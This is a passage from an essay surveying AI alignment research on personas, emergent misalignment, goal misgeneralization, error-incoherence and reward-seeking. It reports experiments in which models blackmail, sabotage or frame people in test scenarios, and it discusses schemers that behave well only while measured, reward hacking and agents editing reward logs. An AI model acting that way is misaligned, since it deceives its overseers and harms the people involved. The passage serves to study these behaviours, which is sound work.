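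The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but every real predictor makes errors. A small bias might be random or might serve some goal, and a calibration score averaged over many predictions could fail to reveal it. The essay also concedes that a perfect predictor could write instructions that would be catastrophic if someone followed them. It claims only that a predictor is less likely to do this by accident than a system that maximises a reward.

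### Training as evidence about a character

The simulator view needs an account of what fine-tuning changes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that portrays it. They predict that each training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response in that situation.

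Their account explains a surprising result known as emergent misalignment. Researchers trained language models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. Suppose that a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody asked for. If the probability that the Assistant is malicious starts at 1%, one such example raises it to 34%. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant is just as likely to write it, and the probability stays at 1%. When researchers added such requests to the training prompts, the same code no longer made the models malicious elsewhere. (Real fine-tuning changes the weights in many small steps, so the percentages only illustrate the logic.)

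Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the feature that most strongly controlled this malicious behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened something the network had already learned from text.

Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about the need to hide its "secret goal", and Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips. They doubt that any of its later training encouraged paperclips, which are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The test shows that the network drew the goal's content from such writing, but it doesn't show that Claude had a secret goal, because the researchers' words had already given the character one.

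### Changing the text to change the character

If a model learns its characters from text, changing that text should change how the model behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios that tempt an AI system to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, the system learns from emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

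The researchers suspected that Claude's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, hadn't covered situations like these, and that Claude therefore treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in stories do. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI system a name other than Claude. If the good behaviour belonged to the network as a whole, the name shouldn't matter. But Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often when the system was called Claude, so the change of name can't be the whole explanation.

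They then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across the three scenarios.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI system resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with fuller reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
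| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

The advice is the most interesting case because the user faces the dilemma and the AI system only talks about it. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on the advice also produced the best overall results on a broader set of tests, whereas training directly on the temptations did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits.

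In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents instead of conversations. They used descriptions of Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, then added a small amount of ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model wasn't copying a solution to the test. The simulator view predicts this result, although the experiment doesn't show how much each kind of document contributed because the two were mixed.

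In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled study of pretraining, comparing four models of 6.9 billion weights each that were trained on different text about AI. They filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training text. For two others, they added AI-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AI systems chose harmful actions in one model's documents and safe actions in the other's.

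They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a safe and a harmful option. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no added documents were based on them.

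| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, questions covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Safe examples added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because each covered question had thousands of matching documents. Only the safe examples changed the answers to new questions. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with safe examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. However, the model with harmful examples also did better than the ordinary model after fine-tuning, so a model does not simply become whatever it reads about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later.

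The models in the study were too weak to carry out long tasks, so the researchers measured which action each model chose in a sentence or two. They also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different starting weights, and they didn't include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Some of Anthropic's other results were less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues report that after the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on temptations similar to those in the tests, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who had helped write the account of persona selection, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.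 This is compatible with the good results from the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and some worked badly. They also found that a model trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what "you" believe, because it had learned about the character more thoroughly than it had learned to be that character.

### Goals behind the character

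The network may have a goal of its own and portray the Assistant only as long as that is useful. People who worry about this often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. If the network does have such a goal, improving the Assistant's behaviour wouldn't show developers what the network would do once it stopped portraying the Assistant.

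Defenders of the simulator view reply that such a goal would have made the network's predictions worse. Suppose that 30% of texts about the bypass support it, but a hidden goal makes the network give support a probability of 60%. Its expected loss on that choice rises by 0.18 nats, so training would push against the goal. Defenders therefore expect any goals in the output to come from the people who wrote the text. They add that a network's ability to run a different agent isn't evidence that it does.

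This is a good reply to the idea of a goal that constantly affects the output. It barely applies to a goal that affects the output only in situations missing from the training text, because such a goal adds nothing to the loss. Training would work against such a goal only indirectly, if the machinery for it took up capacity the network could use for prediction.

The reply also applies only to pretraining. In RL, a network can gain reward by moving away from what any human author would have written. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models for this reason, and warned that the distinction between simulator and character might no longer hold after RL. AlphaZero shows that RL can train a network to pursue a goal skilfully even if it has never read about any characters.

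Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for trained assistants. At one extreme, the network simply runs characters, and only the characters have goals. At the other, the network is the shoggoth, with goals of its own. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that switches characters whenever this earns more reward. Suppose a network can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could answer as Bob when someone asks about those games and as Alice the rest of the time. The system as a whole would then deceive the user, even though neither character lies.

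They give two reasons to expect most goals to remain with the characters. Later training may mainly bring out abilities that pretraining created, and reusing an existing character is simpler than building a new agent. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers use more RL, though they hadn't noticed their model becoming less accurate during 2025, when the use of RL grew substantially.

Their experiments support neither extreme. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. A shoggoth with a strong goal of its own would have less reason to do so. But in another experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. On heads, Claude would solve a problem about dice, and on tails it would write a program for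 poisoning a city's water. Sonnet wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while its base model typically split close to 50–50 between the two results.

The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected words attributed to someone else. The network may have adopted those preferences, or the Assistant's traits may simply carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment can distinguish these explanations. In either case, a prompt could once have switched the preference on or off, but further training made it persist even when the Assistant wasn't speaking. The experiment doesn't show whether RL or another part of that training was responsible.

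Kutasov and colleagues followed some models through RL, and the improvements from the constitution documents lasted. But they used environments that reward harmless behaviour, so the rewarded actions were also the ones the character favoured. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments where cheating earns a reward.

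## Whether lower prediction error brings better-directed action

The five views imply different answers to whether a network gets better at acting steadily towards a goal as its loss falls, which experimenters can study directly. The prediction loss scores one token at a time, with the correct preceding text always in the context. Reaching a goal usually takes many steps, and each one builds on the network's own earlier steps, including its mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token has an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

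### Predicting the steps of an optimiser

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this in a very simple setting. They wrote a program that walks to the lowest point of a smooth valley, then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict its steps. The height of the valley at position $x$ is

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b),$$

where $b$ is the lowest point and the matrix $A$ makes the valley 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. A position consists of four numbers. The program always takes the steepest way down, in steps of a fixed size. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 walks of 4,096 steps each and wrote every position and step as a string of digits, which gave them about 4.5 billion tokens.

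The researchers trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million weights on ordinary next-token prediction. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling in model size reduced it by about the same percentage. They then had each model walk by itself from 4,096 starting points. The model predicted a step, code added it to the position, and the model predicted the next step from there, 2,048 times in a row.

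Such walks can miss the lowest point because their average end point is in the wrong place, which is *bias*, or because their end points are scattered around that average, which is *variance*. Larger models had less of both and got closer to the lowest point, so in this experiment a lower loss did bring better-directed action. But bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The smallest models lost the program's path early and got stuck, while larger ones followed it for longer. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over long sequences.

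However, the experiment made the objective easy to learn. Every walk in the training data headed for the same lowest point, so no other objective fitted the data as well as the right one, whereas "reach something red" did in the maze with red doors. The comparison also slightly favours the conclusion, because steps of a fixed size rarely land exactly on the lowest point, and even a perfect copy of the program would leave some scatter.

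### Error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues used the same two quantities to study large language models. If a model answers a question many times, its average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and *error-incoherence* is the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose three models each answer a question four times, and the correct answer is 10.

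| Model | Answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 15, 15 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| B | 6, 8, 14, 16 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 94% |
| C | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Models A and B are about equally inaccurate, but A always errs in the same direction and B doesn't. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used an equivalent formula for probabilities, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

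They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, bugs in real software, and questions about whether an AI system would accept being switched off. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

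Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance, as theory predicts, but an agent usually can't average actions that it can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues see this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They don't extend this conclusion to bad goals that developers did train for. A system's bias comes partly from failing to do what training rewarded and partly from the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted.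 Hägele and colleagues worry that this gap, a failure of outer alignment, will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence", and critics objected that this isn't what the word normally means. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that a system with tiny errors, like Model C, can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random. One of the researchers agreed that the word had confused readers, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

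The coding results show how odd the measure can be. If an agent passes a software test with probability $p$, its average error on that test is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence is $p$. An agent that passes nine times in ten therefore counts as 90% incoherent on the test, compared with 10% for an agent that passes once in ten.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the paper, replied that the measure describes what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. Developers already work hard to reduce the total, and he wants to know what kind will remain. He would prefer them to vary, because an unintended aim that changes from one run to the next is less likely to have a cumulative effect.

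RobertM's second objection is that the small walking models had a high bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were heading for some other point. The models' falling bias is therefore little evidence about systems that could do what developers want but pursue something else. Sohl-Dickstein didn't see why the distinction mattered, and answered that trends measured in small systems have often predicted the behaviour of large ones. That is true of prediction loss, but a trend in bias caused by a lack of skill needn't carry over to bias caused by a different goal.

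They also disagree about AI systems that behave well until they can safely stop doing so. Sohl-Dickstein says such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something its developers don't want. This is right if the system acts on its goal during the test, but RobertM worries that it would behave well as long as anyone was measuring it.

RobertM thinks most of the experiments show error-incoherence holding steady or falling as models grow. Sohl-Dickstein sees the opposite in two of the three settings, the walking models and a survey in which people judged the more intelligent of 60 animals, people, AI models and organisations to be less coherent. The survey adds little because it measures opinions. Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent, fits the results for language models.

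The link between reasoning length and error-incoherence is the most robust finding, but its cause is unclear. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so length may only reflect difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but the long attempts had much higher error-incoherence. Another critic suggested that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the question rather than the model. In the same paper, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which also counts against length as the cause. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is already unsure what to do.

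### How next-token training can miss a plan

A model can also reach a low average loss without learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle about a star-shaped network of paths. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central point, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the centre and the goal. The model has to write out the points on the path from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to trace the path back from the goal and reverse it.

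Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 of these puzzles until the models got every training example right. On new puzzles of exactly the same shape, they did no better than choosing an arm at random. With five arms, they were right about 20% of the time.

This happens because the context always contains the correct path so far during training. After the first point, the model can find each later one by looking up the only connection that leads outwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first point still requires planning, and the later points no longer help the model learn to plan. Suppose tracing the path back takes five operations, and the network could use any of ten at each stage. Only one of the 100,000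 combinations predicts the first point better than chance, so small changes to the weights don't gradually improve the prediction.

The failure barely raises the average loss. Suppose an arm has 20 points, and a model guesses evenly among five arms and then predicts every other point correctly. Its loss is 1.61 for the guess and zero afterwards, an average of 0.08 per point, but it takes the wrong arm 80% of the time. This is an extreme version of the objective mismatch found in model-based RL.

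Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random first point into the context, the trained models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, which requires no planning, even small models solved the puzzle.

A next-token predictor could also solve the original puzzle, and it must do so to reach the lowest possible loss. But training stalls before the predictor learns to solve it.

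### How far the failure extends

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found in *The Depth Ceiling* that next-token training can teach models to make short plans. They asked each model for only the first point on a path and didn't let it write out any reasoning. A small transformer learned to trace back three steps but not four. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached five steps after fine-tuning, and the newer GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven.

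The main obstacle seems to be discovering the method. Models that Xu and colleagues trained on six-step puzzles never did better than chance, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve puzzles of up to eight steps. Models trained to write out each step of the search solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Current assistants usually reason in writing before they answer, so these limits apply mainly to plans that a model must make without writing out its reasoning.

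Changing the prediction task also helps. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models to predict the next two tokens instead of one raised accuracy on a two-armed puzzle from 50% to 100%, even though the models still wrote one token at a time when tested. The paper also proves that, in a simplified model, the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then trace back from it. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when models learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On arithmetic puzzles, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

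*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that training a model to predict several tokens ahead failed on a puzzle with five arms, but a model that learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models trained with another modified objective that solved close to 100% of the puzzles. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect results from diffusion models, which needn't generate text from left to right. All these methods still train models to predict, so the results count only against one form of prediction.

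The star is also an unusually bad case for next-token training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes it as a minimal adversarial example, meaning one that exposes a weakness as simply as possible. When Huang and colleagues used a tree that branches at every point, the correct path so far no longer revealed the next step, and models began to learn planning from ordinary next-token training. Their planning improved further with more data and larger models.

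The effect on language models therefore depends on how often ordinary text allows a similar cheat. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories allow one, though they didn't test this. A network could learn to resolve a conflict using the backstory already on the page, without learning that a writer has to plan the backstory first.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A network may reach a very low prediction error without learning the structure behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits well enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of force that also applies to many other problems.

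Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. In new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between each planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

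*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, treats the cause of this failure as unclear. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so the network may have had no way to learn the planets' masses from positions alone. That could explain part of the failure, but not why some of the formulas left out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

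Experiments with the board game Othello suggest a more general explanation. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The models often got the board wrong, but the legal next moves on the reconstructed board were still the same as on the real one. The models had kept the distinctions needed to predict the next move and lost others.

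These losses can matter when someone wants to act. To plan a spacecraft's course, a pilot has to know what will happen if the engine fires. A network could predict undisturbed orbits almost perfectly and still be unable to predict this, because its training data contains no engine firings.

### Why agents need models but models need no goals

There is a stronger case that achieving goals requires prediction than that better prediction improves action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They use "world model" to mean estimates of how likely each state of the environment is to follow each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and Vafa and colleagues use it for the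 structure of states behind a sequence of data.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where an agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent goals, each made up of at most $n$ subgoals. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. An observer who knows only which action the agent would choose for each goal can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

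$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition happens half the time and an agent succeeds 90% as often as the best agent, the limit falls from 0.075 when $n$ is 101 to 0.024 when $n$ is 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 30% of the time. An observer asks the robot to bet on whether more than $k$ of its next 100 pushes will open the door, and the robot succeeds if it bets correctly. A competent robot bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and on "$k$ or fewer" when $k$ is large, switching at around 30. The observer can therefore estimate the probability from where the robot switches, even if nothing inside the robot is labelled as a model of the door.

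Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need such a model if its goals concern only the result of its next action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

The converse, that a system with an accurate world model must be an agent, doesn't follow. A world model contains probabilities but no values, so a robot trying to open the door and a robot trying to keep it shut could use the same one. In the theorem, the goals come from whoever instructs the agent. Richens and colleagues also mention that an agent with an accurate model could still perform badly because it makes planning errors. But a developer could turn an accurate predictor into an agent by adding a goal and a planning program.

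### What would settle the question

These results support parts of all five views. The orbit result supports Sutton's view, because the network predicted what it observed without learning the law behind it. The same result is a problem for Bengio, whose Scientist AI has to give accurate answers about what would happen if someone acted differently. But the theorem does not rule out the goal-free predictor he wants to build.

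The walking models provide some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Training on prediction alone produced networks that moved towards an end, and the more accurate networks did so better. But that end came from the training data and was not a strange new one. The star puzzle fits Turner's view best, since reversing the order of the answer changed what the network learned, even though both versions describe the same path. If language models portray characters, Sonnet 4's answers about being disconnected could have changed because different characters replied on different attempts, but simple uncertainty would also explain the changes.

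None of the experiments measured both loss and steadiness in networks that could have learned more than one goal. In a better test, researchers would train networks of increasing size purely to predict the records of agents travelling to a target. As in the maze with red doors, two descriptions of the target would fit all the records. Each network would then act by itself on journeys of increasing length, in places where the two descriptions fit different targets. The researchers would sometimes block the route or move a target, and would measure how often the network reached each target and whether it recovered from these changes.

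If networks with a lower loss kept to one target for longer, whichever one it was, better prediction would bring steadier pursuit of a goal even where the data didn't determine which goal. If the networks followed one target or the other depending on whose record they seemed to be continuing, the goals would belong to the characters in those records. If networks with the same loss differed greatly in how steadily they acted, the loss would be a poor guide to how steadily a network pursues a goal. Repeating the test after a short period of RL would show how much steadiness comes from training a network on the results of its own actions.

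## Which goals training leaves behind

A network can steadily and skilfully pursue a goal its designers never intended. The walking models' loss had only one lowest point, but in most training several goals would earn the same score, so the score doesn't determine which one the network learns. Experiments with small game-playing agents show which goals they tend to learn. Language models add a further possibility, because their training text includes descriptions of training and they can form beliefs about what their grader rewards.

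### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a computer game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and became good at the game.

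The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They could not have learned this from its training score, because seeking the coin and heading right both earn 10 points on every training level, like the two goals in the maze with red doors.

Even the score on the new levels can mislead, because a character running right often bumps into the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

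The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. If an agent that runs right picks up 55% of those coins by accident, its average reward falls only from 10 to 9.91. But the other 98% of levels reward both goals equally, so nothing in them counteracts even this small incentive to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More varied training was less effective in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large part of the maze.

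The agent's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the end wall as well as the goal of running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The training method also used a critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. From the same rewards, the part that acts had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

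Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because they depend on simpler features or because progress towards them comes more often. Two of their other experiments illustrate this. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good way to get rewards. When keys became plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them could not help it get rewards.

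These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not that the agent was running an internal search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A network with no memory might have learned only to move right and to jump when something was in the way.

### Which motives survive training

Unlike the agent in CoinRun, a capable language model has a concept of being trained, so its possible goals include reward itself and whatever it could achieve after training. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* as a way to work out which goals could survive training.

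They start from the fact that RL strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions. A *motive*, in their sense, is a computation that favours the actions it expects to bring about some result. Motives therefore gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Mallen and Shlegeris illustrate this with a diagram of cause and effect for an agent that writes code:

1. The agent's actions determine how many tests its code passes and what score a reward model gives it.
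2. Those two numbers add up to the reward.
3. The reward determines which motives training strengthens, and so which ones influence the model after release.
4. Influence after release can bring power and resources, which are useful for almost any long-term goal.

To assess a motive, find the thing it pursues on the diagram and ask whether pursuing it would also make training strengthen that motive. Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and a reward model that gives up to five points but is too easily impressed by confident summaries. (These numbers are invented.)

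| What the agent pursues | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user wants | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Passing tests, and nothing else | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Passing tests and impressing the reward model | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Paperclips, decades from now | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The agent that wants paperclips is what Carlsmith calls a schemer. It earns the full 15 points so that it can keep its influence after training. An agent with a collection of habits can also earn 15, if it has a suitable habit for each part of the reward. An agent with the motive the developers intended earns less because the grader is flawed.

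Training strengthens some motives only if the agent lacks certain opportunities. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can get one only by writing good code, training will strengthen the motive. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, it will get a high number without earning any reward that would strengthen that behaviour.

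When several motives earn the same reward, reward alone can't determine which one training produces. Counting arguments favour distant goals, because there are so many of them. But an agent with a distant goal has to work out that earning reward serves that goal, a step that an agent pursuing reward directly can skip. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that if training never requires this extra reasoning, the agent may gradually lose the mechanism for it and come to pursue reward for its own sake. The agent that hoarded keys is a simple example of an agent that keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped serving its purpose.

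Habits are quick to apply, which favours a patchwork of habits over a more general motive to score well. But when an agent has no habit for a task and can work out what would score well, training strengthens the general motive. Its advantage may be small if developers use only a few kinds of grader, because a few habits would then be enough.

The intended motive can also survive training despite its lower score. Training can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries, and many current models probably finish RL without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their scores. Early accidents can also have lasting effects. If a grader catches a model's first few attempts at a trick, the model may never try a subtler version that would have worked.

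Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly. This penalises an agent that grabs reward during a test, but not one that behaves well because it wants to be released. Testing could therefore favour hidden aims if developers can't detect them.

Mallen later clarified that the original account should have put more emphasis on what it leaves out. Above all, it omits the effect of an AI system reflecting on its own goals, which might be the main influence on them. It also barely covers how motives could change after release, as AI systems share memories and learn from one another. Mallen compares this to human culture, which explains many human desires that natural selection doesn't.

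Another weakness of the model is that it defines a motive broadly enough to cover any behaviour, even a tendency to close every open bracket. The diagram can show that a motive would survive training, but not whether a network would form it. Researchers need to test trained models to find that out.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, carried out such a test in 2026. They define *reward-seeking* as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a model that scores well without such beliefs is not reward-seeking.

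Telling a model what its grader will reward and seeing what it does can reveal reward-seeking, but can't rule it out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's short account of the study, describes a user asking for a random odd number while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. Other models recognise this kind of prompt as a test and side with the user because they expect the real grader to reward that, so they give the same answer as an honest model.

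In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, all written as if a particular claim were true. Some described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The documents never described an AI system acting on the grader's preference, because a model might simply have copied that behaviour.

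In early experiments the researchers taught each model about only one authority, and the results were impossible to interpret. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions. The model wrote comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to please users might adopt the grader's favourite style on the assumption that users like it too.

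To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues put two authorities in conflict. They trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions, and that another authority $D$ prefers the alternative, $\neg f$, such as ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's code has feature $f$, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

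Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%. The gap of 70 percentage points means the model mostly followed the grader. The gap would be negative if the model had followed the other authority, and close to zero if the documents had made no difference.

For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, the scale Bengio's guardrail uses, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

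The experiments tested three coding-style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program stop. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. Each pair of document sets totalled about 20 million tokens.

### The grader's growing influence

Højmark and colleagues mainly studied o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages, from an RL run meant to improve o3's capabilities that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they retrained 36 models, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then compared the models on 14 sets of programming tasks.

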